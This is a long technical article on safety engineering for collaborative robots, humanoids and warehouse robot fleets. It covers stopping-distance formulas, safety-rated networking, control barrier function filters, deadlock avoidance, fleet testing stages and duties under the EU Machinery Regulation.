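A robot cell does not need a fence. As Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains, integrators can instead use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. When someone walks in, the sequence is:

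1. **Detection.** The person enters the warning field, and the arm slows down. If the fields end 1.5 metres and 3 metres from the arm, a person at 2 metres is a third of the way out from the inner boundary to the outer one, so the arm moves at a third of its normal speed.
2. **Safety logic.** The person crosses into the protective field, and the scanner switches off two signals to the safety controller. A cut cable has the same effect, so this fault also leads to a stop.
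3. **Stop.** The controller demands a stop and the arm brakes. It may then keep its motors powered while a separate monitor checks that it stays still. If it moves, the monitor cuts the power.
4. **Prevention of restart.** The arm stays still for as long as the scanner detects someone in the protective field, whatever commands reach it from the production network.

Whether the arm may restart by itself depends on the sensor. A scanner that covers the whole floor of the cell keeps detecting anyone inside, so the arm can safely resume once they leave. A light curtain detects people only as they cross it, so it can't detect someone already inside the cell. The arm must then wait until a person outside has checked that the cell is empty and pressed a reset button.

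The stopped arm can still delay the rest of the line, because the PLC keeps other arms out of any space the stopped arm is blocking and vehicles may queue for its finished parts.

### How far away the robot has to stop

The protective field must be large enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. Engineers calculate the minimum distance, Sₚ, from everything that can happen during that time:

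Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

- vₕ is the speed at which the person approaches.
- vᵣ is the speed at which the robot approaches.
- Tᵣ is the reaction time, from detection until the brakes act.
- Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while stopping.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor detects it.
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

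Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, covers 0.15 metres while stopping, and has allowances C and Z of 0.2 metres in total:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres

More than half of this distance is the person's own movement, but slowing the robot still shortens it, because a slower robot stops sooner. The warning field slows the robot for this reason. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot needs 0.15 seconds and about 0.04 metres to stop, and the required distance falls to 0.69 metres.

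The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ISO has since moved most of that specification's requirements into Part 2 of ISO 10218, where Annex L now governs the separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) still cites the older specification for the formula, but engineers designing a new cell should take the terms and minimum values from Annex L.

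Light curtains have a simpler formula in a separate standard, ISO 13855. The 2010 edition uses S = KT + C, where K is a fixed approach speed and T is the total time to stop. Motion and Mechatronics gives the 2024 version as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, which has separate terms for the reach allowance and other additions. Part 2 of ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition by date and states that only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. An engineer who follows Part 2 exactly therefore uses the older version.

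The required distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. In the example above, that assumption would cut the required distance from 1.09 to 0.77 metres, too little for somebody walking in at a normal pace.

The robot's own performance also changes with wear, load and floor conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, braking weakens and the sensor becomes less certain. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot that stops only when a person is 2 metres away would then be about 0.86 metres too close. An oil film or a batch of worn brake pads could increase the required distance for many vehicles at once.

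Long distances also reduce output. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues simulated a robot arm near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. Under a conventional distance rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. It finished 994 laps with a safety filter that also let it leave its planned path.

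### Two dangerous failures a year

Each performance level corresponds to a range of *dangerous failures* per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

At the upper bound of PL d, one safety function fails dangerously about once in a million hours. A large site has many such functions. If 500 of them each run for 4,000 hours a year, the expected number is

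500 × 4,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 dangerous failures a year

At the lower bound, this example would have 0.2 failures a year. For Class II robots, Ferraro and colleagues report that manufacturers can keep the established design, in which two channels do the same job so that one fault does not disable the function. Alternatively, they can show a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that limit, the example would have about 0.9 failures a year.

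A dangerous failure leads to an injury only if someone enters the danger area before a technician finds the fault, the robot is moving there, and the person cannot get out of the way. Suppose there are two dangerous failures a year, each fault lasts 40 operating hours, someone enters every 20 hours, and one entry in 50 would cause an injury if the robot did not stop. Each fault then coincides with two entries, so the expected number of injuries is 2 × 2 × (1 ÷ 50) = 0.08 a year, or one in about 12 years. If people entered once a minute, each fault would coincide with 2,400 entries, and an injury would be almost certain. Engineers therefore count how often people come near the robot before they choose a performance level.

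The calculation mainly covers random failures of parts, such as a relay that sticks, which leaves an important gap for fleets. If an integrator sets a protective field 30 centimetres too short and copies it to 500 vehicles, every scanner works as designed but none gives enough protection. The standard method requires engineers to score how well they have defended one safety function against a fault that disables both of its channels, but it does not calculate the chance of one mistake affecting 500 robots.

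### Sending a stop over an ordinary network

A wired stop circuit can be simple, because a broken wire stops the machine. A mobile robot needs a radio link, and ordinary networks lose, delay, repeat and corrupt messages. Engineers can still use such a network by treating it as a *black channel*, which means they assume nothing about how it works and put all the checks in the safety equipment at either end. A safety engineer writing in ELE Times expects the black channel to remain the most important approach for connecting robot controllers to PLCs.

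With PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol, the safety controller continuously sends messages, and the robot may move only while it keeps receiving valid ones that permit movement.

| Network error | How the robot detects it |
|---|---|
| A message is lost or late | A timer runs out |
| An old message arrives again, or messages arrive in the wrong order | The counter in the message has the wrong value |
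| A message from another controller arrives | The identifiers of the sender and receiver do not match |
| Interference changes part of a message | The checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, does not match |

In each case the robot stops. It may keep moving until the timer runs out, so the timer's setting adds to the separation distance. With a limit of 192 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel 19 centimetres after the link fails before it begins to react. A shorter limit would save floor space but cause more needless stops when the radio signal is poor.

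These checks protect against accidental errors but not against attackers. Random interference has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing a message that matches a 32-bit checksum. An attacker can calculate the right checksum, because the formula is public, and can read the counter and identifiers from earlier messages. Someone who controls the link could block a real stop message and replace it with a forged one that permits movement.

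To prevent this, engineers have to authenticate the safety messages or keep attackers off the link. ISO 10218 has separate clauses for safety communications and cybersecurity, and a system can meet one but not the other. Any delay from authentication also increases the separation distance. In the example above, the person and robot together cover 2.6 metres per second, so an extra 5 milliseconds adds 1.3 centimetres.

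An attacker who cannot forge messages may still be able to jam the radio. The robots then stop, as intended, but stopping is safe only if a stationary robot poses no hazard.

### Humanoids that fall when the power goes off

A robot arm can usually lose power safely because its brakes hold the joints in place, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. To stop safely, the humanoid needs power, working sensors and a running balance policy, so its safe stop depends on the software that a safety function is supposed to work without.

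Ding, Cui and colleagues examined this problem at Siemens in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). They had a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid carry a small cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, with a light curtain guarding the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety PLC sent a stop message by radio to a program on the robot's computer, and the balance policy brought the robot to a halt, still standing.

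Engineers can use established methods to calculate a failure rate for everything up to the radio message. For comparison, the team cites a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power, with a total rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well within PL e. In the humanoid, a balance policy and an ordinary computer replace those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for either.

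The humanoid is also slow to stop. Detection, logic and radio together took up to about 0.1 seconds, but the robot then needed between 0.3 and 1 second to come to rest. If it has one foot in the air, it generally has to complete the step first, because an abrupt stop could make it fall.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, using the radio's normal delay. If messages fail and the robot waits for the full 192-millisecond limit, the same figures add up to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The curtain would have to be well away from any point the robot could reach, and farther still if the robot was walking towards it.

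The team interrupted communication 12 times, in four different ways, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds each time. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as about 22%. The team left a full measurement of stopping distances to a later study.

The arrangement also has a security weakness. Laflamme took over this model, the G1 EDU, in the UniBLEed attack, and the program that receives the stop message runs on the robot's ordinary Linux computer. An attacker with root access to that computer could presumably disable the program, and the robot would then keep walking even if the light curtain and the safety PLC worked correctly.

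Another approach is to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops at many points in a task and recorded whether the robot reached a stable standing posture. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate the chance of a safe stop, then ran it on a real G1. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, the robot stops before it reaches a position where stopping would make it fall.

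This could prevent some falls, but the monitor is itself a trained network whose estimate may be wrong. Sun and colleagues also limited it to a known task and environment. A fence beyond the reach of a falling robot is cruder and more dependable. Operators can then cut the power whenever they need to, although the fence takes up floor space and the fall damages the robot.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. ISO 10218 can apply to a humanoid's arms, but it excludes mobility hazards, so it doesn't cover walking and falling, which are the main difficulties.

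### When stopping creates a hazard

Wheeled vehicles can stop without falling, but they may stop in the wrong place. Imagine a warehouse with 50 vehicles, each of which spends 2% of its time in front of an emergency exit. If a fire alarm stops them all, the chance that at least one blocks an exit is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Vehicles that have stopped safely can still make a building more dangerous if they block the exits. Letting them drive clear before they stop would help in a fire, but it relies on their ordinary software and cannot replace the emergency stop. Engineers can instead plan routes that avoid the exits. If each vehicle spends only 0.1% of its time there, the chance that at least one blocks an exit falls to about 5%. Staff also need a way to release the brakes and push a vehicle aside. The same problem arises in robot cells if an arm stops while pinning someone, and ISO includes a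 clause for these cells on movement without drive power.

A stop may also reach too few machines. The group of machines that a button stops is its *span of control*, and Part 2 of ISO 10218 has a separate clause on this for emergency stops. For example, a button beside a cell where a vehicle delivers pallets to an arm may stop the arm and the conveyor but not the vehicle, which takes its orders from the fleet manager and is not on the same circuit. If the vehicle is pressing someone against the conveyor, a colleague who hits that button won't stop the vehicle.

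Making every button stop the whole building would solve this, but one mistaken press would halt hundreds of robots, perhaps in front of exits, and staff might hesitate to use the button. A compromise is to add each vehicle to a cell's emergency stop when it enters and remove it when it leaves. The handover then becomes a safety function too. If the vehicle's entry message is lost, the cell must keep the vehicle out or stop.

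Operators can check which machines each emergency stop button covers by pressing it and recording which ones stop. They need to repeat the test whenever they add a robot or change a route. A "stop all" command in the fleet manager's software counts as an emergency stop only if the whole path from the button to the brakes meets the required performance level.

### Hazards between robots

Some hazards exist only when robots work together. Two arms might carry a long beam at 0.5 metres per second. Someone enters one arm's protective field, and that arm stops at once. The second arm receives its stop command 0.2 seconds later and travels another 10 centimetres, which pulls the beam out of the first arm's gripper. Each arm stopped within its permitted time, so assessing them separately would not reveal the hazard.

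Analysts can look for hazards of this kind with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that many accidents arise from unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands between them, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, unnecessary, early, late or cut short.

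For the two arms and the beam, the answers might be:

| Stop command to the second arm | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The arm drags the beam towards the person | One safety function stops both arms |
| Late | The beam slips out of the first gripper | Engineers measure the delay between the stops and keep it within what the grippers can tolerate |
| Ends too soon | The second arm restarts while the first is still | One reset releases both arms |
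| Unnecessary | Both arms halt with the beam in the air | The grippers keep hold of the beam without power |

One robot can also weaken another's protection without any fault or attack. A vehicle that brings a pallet through a light curtain would stop the cell on every delivery, so engineers may *mute* (briefly suspend) the curtain while the pallet passes. During that time, the curtain does not detect a person who walks in beside the pallet.

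The risk increases if the vehicle can trigger the muting by radio. A false position report, a bad update or malicious code could then switch off the cell's protection while the vehicle is somewhere else. Engineers can avoid this by using sensors at the entrance that recognise the shape and movement of a pallet. They can also set a short time limit on the muting and leave no gap beside the pallet wide enough for a person.

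## Software limits and tests for learned fleet behaviour

A protective stop acts after a person or object has come too close, and a fleet that triggers one every few minutes gets little work done. Engineers therefore also build limits into the robots' software that correct a learned policy's bad commands before they reach the motors. These limits usually run on the same ordinary computers as the policy, so they can reduce collisions and jams but cannot replace the certified stops that protect people.

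### How a filter corrects a command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as "drive forward at 1 metre per second".
2. A model of the robot predicts the effect of that command.
3. The filter compares the prediction with a limit, such as a minimum distance from other robots.
4. If the command respects the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, an optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the proposed one and sends that instead.

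The limit has to take effect early, because a robot about to touch its neighbour may already be moving too fast to avoid it. A *control barrier function* deals with this by limiting how quickly robots may use up their safety margin. For two robots that are a distance d apart and must stay at least D apart, the margin can be

h = d² − D²

It is positive while the robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. The filter then enforces

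dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a number that engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. If it starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which is never negative.

To turn this into a speed limit, let c be the closing speed, the rate at which the distance falls. Then d² changes at a rate of −2dc, while D² stays the same:

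−2dc ≥ −α(d² − D²), so c ≤ α(d² − D²) ÷ 2d

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other and are 2 metres apart, with D = 1 metre and α = 1 per second. The limit is

c ≤ 1 × (2² − 1²) ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75 metres per second

At 1.5 metres the limit falls to 0.42 metres per second, at 1.1 metres to about 0.1, and at 1 metre to zero.

If both policies output a speed of 1 metre per second, the robots would approach each other at 2 metres per second. The closest permitted pair of commands to these is 0.375 metres per second each, which gives a closing speed of 0.75 metres per second. If only one robot has a filter and the other continues at 1 metre per second, the first has to reverse at 0.25 metres per second to keep the same closing speed.

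*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on real robots over the internet. A filter of this kind keeps every pair of robots apart, whatever code the researchers upload, and updates more than 30 times a second. At 0.75 metres per second, two robots can get as much as 2.5 centimetres closer between updates, so D needs a small allowance.

The calculation assumes that a robot can change speed at once, as does the simple robot model in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016). A heavy vehicle needs time to brake. At Georgia Tech, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, allowed for this by limiting the closing speed to

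c ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

where a₁ and a₂ are the hardest braking each robot can manage. If both can brake at 2 metres per second squared and have 1 metre to spare, the limit is √8, or about 2.83 metres per second. Now suppose one carries a heavy load and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. From that speed the pair needs 8 ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 1.33 metres to stop, so they end up 33 centimetres too close. Wang and colleagues prove that robots can safely estimate one another's braking, provided that no estimate is higher than the true value.

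The collision-avoidance filter was tested on three small robots and a larger one that swapped places across a rectangle. It divides the avoiding between robots in proportion to their braking ability. The small robots could brake at 2 metres per second squared and the large one at 0.5, so a small robot did 80% of the avoiding when it met the large one. The small robots turned aside, the large one kept going, and all four reached their destinations. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, which a warehouse robot would have to get from its own sensors or from messages.

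### A simulated warehouse with lost messages

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) tests a filter that has to work when some messages between groups of robots are missing. The simulation has four groups, each with a coordinator that has the exact positions of its own robots. The groups send one another their robots' positions over an unreliable link. When a message is missing, a neural network estimates its contents from earlier messages.

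The robots move on a grid. At each step, a robot can move one cell up, down, left or right, or wait. The filter for each group works as follows:

1. The group's policy proposes a move for every robot.
2. The filter marks every cell that a robot from another group could occupy after the next step. On open floor, that is five cells per robot.
3. It rejects the proposal if a robot would hit a shelf or enter a marked cell, or if two robots in the group would enter the same cell or swap places.
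4. After a rejection, it tries changing one robot's move, then two, and accepts the first combination that passes.
5. If it finds none within 500 tries, the whole group waits.

The team ran 100 random simulations for each fleet size, with a 20% chance of losing a message between groups. It observed no collisions.

| Robots | Moves the filter changed | Average combinations tried |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.45% | 3.79 |
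| 60 | 5.48% | 16.44 |
| 80 | 7.90% | 24.15 |
| 90 | 6.54% | 35.63 |
| 100 | 7.34% | 24.68 |

The filter changed fewer than 8% of moves, so most moves were the policy's own. No collisions occurred in 100 simulations, but the true rate at any one fleet size could still be as high as about 3% of runs. Sun and colleagues also tested task completion with 40% and 60% message loss, but they report collisions only for 20%. They don't report how many collisions happened with the filter off, and training had already penalised the policy for collisions, so the filter's own contribution is unclear.

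The study also contains a proof, which covers less than the simulations. It shows that if the filter has the correct positions of the other groups' robots and an accurate model of how they move, any combination that passes the checks avoids a collision with another group at the next step, whatever the other robots do.

After a lost message, the filter has only an estimated position, so the proof no longer applies. If the estimate is two cells off along an aisle, the filter marks only one of the five cells that the robot could occupy next. The simulations suggest that such errors rarely led to collisions, but they do not rule collisions out. The grid also leaves out braking distances and the robots' different shapes.

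### Robots that stay safe but stop working

A filter can prevent collisions and still stop work. In the head-on example, the permitted speed falls towards zero as the robots approach the 1-metre limit. Each policy keeps outputting "forward", but the nearest permitted command is to stand still. A slight offset may let the robots slide past each other on an open floor, but in a narrow aisle they stay where they are, even though neither has broken its limit.

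*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* calls the missing property *liveness*, meaning that robots keep making progress until they reach their goals. In 2016, Wang and colleagues saw that robots with conflicting goals sometimes deadlocked, so they remained safe but did not finish their tasks. In crowds, the limits for different neighbours could also conflict, leaving a robot with no permitted command.

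Magnus Egerstedt, one of the team, explained in Inside Science's *Teams Of Robots Coordinate Tight, Crash-less Maneuvers* (2016) that with a hundred robots, a collision is always possible somewhere nearby, so cautious safety software keeps taking over and "the robots just stop doing stuff."

His team's filter reduced this problem by intervening later. When small robots in a square had to swap places, they circled tightly round one another and drove on. Nobody had told them which way to circle. The filter helped produce this emergent coordination, so engineers have to test the filter and the policy together.

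Later methods either break a deadlock after it has formed or prevent it. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* notes that prevention generally gives smoother movement. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) aims to prevent deadlock where corridors cross. Its central controller allows only one robot at a time into a conflict zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. When the controller picks the permitted commands closest to the intended ones, it also favours a particular crossing order without enforcing it. For example, if robot 2 should yield, a pair of commands scores better when robot 1 accelerates more.

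The proof looks at what happens if every robot is standing still before the crossing is clear:

1. A small change in acceleration does not immediately alter a stationary robot's safety margin, so the distance limit has no effect on the choice of acceleration at that moment.
2. The choice then depends on each robot's ordinary controller, which wants to move forward, and on the preferences.
3. If one robot has preference over all the others, the calculation gives at least one robot a positive acceleration, so the standstill ends.

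This rules out a permanent standstill of the whole group, but it does not guarantee that every robot finishes its journey. It also requires a larger safety margin, because the controller's calculation may slightly exceed the distance limit. In the simulations, robots with a radius of 1 metre had a margin of 4 metres on top of their stopping distance.

Rostomyan and colleagues simulated only two robots. When they reversed the preference, the robots crossed in the opposite order. In another run, a fault made robot 1 brake 10 metres from the centre of the crossing, and robot 2, which had been yielding, went first. If robot 1 fails inside the zone, robot 2 stops at the edge and presumably has to wait until someone removes robot 1.

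### Switching to a simpler controller

If the policy keeps proposing bad commands, or the filter cannot find a permitted one, engineers can design the system to take control away from the policy. A monitor checks the robot's state and, when it finds a problem, switches to a *fallback controller*, a simple program that might brake in a straight line or drive slowly to a parking place. Because this program has few rules, engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than they can verify a neural network.

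The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the robot still has room to stop. Suppose a robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a line it must not cross. The fallback brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop the robot. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and switching takes another 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel 0.2 metres before it starts to brake. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever a check finds the robot less than 0.45 metres from the line.

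A monitor can also check for earlier signs of trouble, such as old position messages or a growing gap between predicted and actual movement. If a filter that normally changes 5% of commands starts changing 20%, the policy may be operating in conditions it was not trained for. The policy should regain control only after the readings have been normal for some time, or the robot could switch back and forth between the policy and its fallback.

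In the warehouse study, the filter's fallback is to make the whole group wait, without checking that waiting is safe. Other groups will keep clear of the waiting robots if all the position estimates are correct, but a robot from a group with a wrong estimate could drive into one of them.

The fallback may also stop a group needlessly. With 100 robots in four equal groups, each group has 25. The number of ways to change no more than two moves is

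1 + (25 × 4) + (300 × 4²) = 4,901

The filter tries at most 500 of these, so it can miss a safe one. It averaged fewer than 36 tries, which suggests that such misses were uncommon, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often a group had to wait.

A fallback that suits one robot may not suit a fleet. If every robot waits when its messages stop, one failed radio access point could leave dozens standing in aisles and crossings. Engineers may need to let a robot finish clearing a crossing before it waits, if its own sensors show a free path.

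### Limits on the fleet as a whole

A filter on each robot can't stop 30 robots from all choosing the same short cut. To prevent this, operators can limit how many robots may do something at once. Some invented examples show how such limits work:

- **Entering an area.** A crossing might admit one robot and a picking aisle six. Operators can find the right number by adding robots until output stops rising. The puck-pushing robots passed that point with the fourth robot.
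- **Changing task.** A false signal tells all 200 robots in a warehouse to drop their work and go elsewhere. If only 10 may change task each minute and a supervisor needs three minutes to notice, the mistake affects 30 robots instead of 200.
- **Using a shared resource.** If each robot draws 3 kilowatts while charging and the supply can provide 60, no more than 20 may charge at once.

A single program should keep each count, and the policies should not be able to change it. If a robot inside a limited area stops reporting, the program has to keep counting it as present.

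Limits can cause new deadlocks because they make robots wait. For example, a robot with a low battery might wait for a charger in the only aisle out of the charging area, blocking the robots that are ready to leave. The reservation rule for the ring of four vehicles would prevent this if it covered both the charger and the exit aisle.

A limit on task changes is especially important if robots can agree on a change among themselves. Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026) demonstrated such agreement in *SyncSBC*, using eight small robots at the University of Utah. Each robot has one distance sensor and a neural network that uses recent readings to classify the group as circling, gathering or spreading out. The robots share these classifications with their neighbours and move on to the next behaviour when they agree.

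In one run, the robots switched from circling to gathering within 0.09 seconds of one another. In another run, without the step that synchronises them, the last robot switched 18 seconds after the first. A fast switch is useful if the robots' judgement is right, but an operator might prefer a slower switch because, if the judgement is wrong, the whole fleet changes before anyone can intervene.

### Robots that check themselves against the group

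SyncSBC can also help find faulty robots. A robot whose judgement keeps differing from the group's raises its estimate of the probability that it is behaving abnormally. In one test, Raveendra and colleagues halted one robot while the other seven spread out. In another, they gave two of the eight robots different controllers. In both tests, the estimates rose for the altered robots.

These two staged tests show that the method can work, but the team gives no rates for missed faults or false alarms. The method also relies on the abnormal robot to assess itself, which a robot whose computer has failed cannot do. Malicious code could also make an infected robot report that it is normal.

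The majority may also be wrong. If a bad update changes six of eight robots, the two healthy ones will differ from the majority and may flag themselves as faulty.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given where the group is. A separate test then classifies the robot as normal or antagonistic. This method does not rely on the robot to assess itself, but it does need trustworthy measurements of where the robots are.

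### Group decisions based on false information

False information can also affect robots' collective decisions. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules by which a group can choose between options. Under the copying rule, a robot adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Under *cross-inhibition*, which resembles how honeybees choose a nest, a robot that hears an opposing opinion becomes undecided. Only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion.

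In a simplified example, 60 of 100 robots favour option A and 40 favour option B. The two options are equally good, and each robot hears from one other robot chosen at random.

- **Copying.** About 60 × 0.4 = 24 robots switch from A to B, and 40 × 0.6 = 24 switch from B to A. The group is still split 60 to 40.
- **Cross-inhibition.** The same 24 robots on each side become undecided, which leaves 36 for A and 16 for B. If the 48 undecided robots then follow those two groups in proportion, the split becomes about 69 to 31.

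Cross-inhibition enlarges one option's lead. Copying leaves the lead unchanged on average, so even a little false information can decide the outcome. If the false information favours A and B equally, it gradually pulls the group back to an even split.

In the study, robots also announced an option for longer if they had rated it highly, which favours the better option. When the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, copying produced a stable majority only if no more than about 5% of updates came from sources other than opinions representative of the group. With cross-inhibition, the group kept a clear majority until that share reached about 17% or 40%, depending on how robots reacted to information from those other sources.

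Cross-inhibition sometimes leads the group to agree on the worse option. That may not matter when robots choose between two clear aisles, because either choice is better than none. But when they are deciding whether an area is safe to enter, a stalemate that keeps them out is better than an agreement to enter an unsafe area.

The team ran 24 experiments with 50 small physical robots, and the results followed the trends in its models. Robots sometimes relied on their own reading of the floor's colour instead of a neighbour's opinion, but nobody altered any messages, so the findings about altered messages come only from the models. In the models, false messages, stubborn robots and independent readings have the same average effect. Zakir and colleagues warn that this average can hide differences in small or spread-out groups. For instance, an attacker who altered only the messages of one well-placed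 robot might have more influence than the models predict.

### Testing from one robot to the whole fleet

In 2016 the roboticist Carlo Pinciroli, who was not involved in Egerstedt's work, told Inside Science that he wanted to see the filter tested with much larger groups and with robots that break down. Recent studies still tend to test large groups and breakdowns separately. Rostomyan and colleagues simulated a breakdown with two robots, while Sun and colleagues simulated up to 100 robots but no breakdowns.

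Engineers can combine such tests in a sequence that adds one source of trouble at a time:

| Stage | What engineers test | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | The policy, filter and fallback with different loads, floors and worn brakes | Anything that needs a second robot, such as two filters that bring each other to a halt |
| Pairs | Head-on meetings, crossings and sudden stops | Jams and circular waits among three or more robots |
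| Mixed software versions | Every pairing of versions that may share the site | Problems that need three versions, or a version that arrives later |
| Lost and false messages | Missing, late and repeated messages, and believable false ones | Channels and attacks that nobody thought to include |
| Full scale in simulation | The whole fleet for several days, with breakdowns | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as dirt, radio shadows or unexpected behaviour by people |
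| Staged operation | A few real robots at first, then more, under close supervision | Rare faults, and triggers that do not appear during the trial |

Testing mixed versions takes more work as versions accumulate. Four versions make 10 pairings, including each version with itself, and eight make 36. Limiting the number of versions on a site keeps testing manageable. Wang and colleagues proved that two robots stay safe when their filters let them approach the limit at different rates. The proof does not cover other differences, such as a robot with no filter or two policies that learned to pass on opposite sides.

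Tests of message loss should include long interruptions as well as random losses. If each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing ten in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But a metal shelf that blocks the radio could cause ten losses in a row every time a robot passes it. False but plausible messages should be tested separately, because a filter that handles a missing position may still accept a wrong one.

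Full-scale simulation has to use the policy the fleet will run. Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of policies for each fleet size, so their result for 100 robots does not show that policies trained with 40 would work with 100. By contrast, Raveendra and colleagues trained their network on eight simulated robots and also tested it in simulation with five and sixteen. The simulation also has to run long enough to reveal slow problems, since the deadlocks in Cao's simulated warehouse took more than a day to choke traffic.

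A trial on the real site can then show what the simulator left out. After any later change, engineers should return to the earliest stage it could affect. If they change a filter setting, they should repeat the tests with pairs of robots. A heavier load changes how quickly a robot can stop, so they should start again with one robot.

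## Legal duties for connected and learning machines

Most of the tests and limits described so far are voluntary. In the European Union, some protections against hacking and unsafe learning will become compulsory for new machines on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006.

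The Regulation puts most duties on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, meet the requirements in Annex III and declare that the machine complies. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Machines lawfully on the market before the change may stay there, and as a result many fleets will include both robots built to the old rules and robots built to the new ones.

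### What manufacturers have to build in

These parts of Annex III matter most for fleets:

| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software. |
| 1.2.1 | Control systems must withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. |
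| 1.2.1, for self-evolving machines | The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. |
| 1.2.6 | Losing power or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. |
| 3.2.4 | Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a function that lets a human supervisor receive alerts and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If this function is inactive, the machine must not operate. |
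| 3.3 | An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it orders. |

The manufacturer's duty depends largely on which attacks are "reasonably foreseeable". Now that researchers have published UniPwn and UniBLEed, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an attack over Bluetooth was unforeseeable. A walking humanoid falls when it loses power, which makes section 1.2.6 hard to meet. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, Annex III allows the manufacturer to fall short but requires it to come as close as possible.

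The limit on self-evolving machines covers what task a robot does and where it goes, but not how it coordinates with other robots. Two vehicles could learn to pass on the left, or to signal with a slight swerve, while staying within their permitted task and space.

Fleet learning also raises the question of who is responsible for a robot that changes after its sale. Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless they are a private user changing their own machine. A change counts only if it meets three conditions:

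1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Retraining a vehicle to drive faster probably counts as a substantial modification if the operator then has to add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller. Retraining that only changes the side on which the vehicle passes others probably does not. Planned updates from the manufacturer do not count either, but the original risk assessment has to cover any foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended learning.

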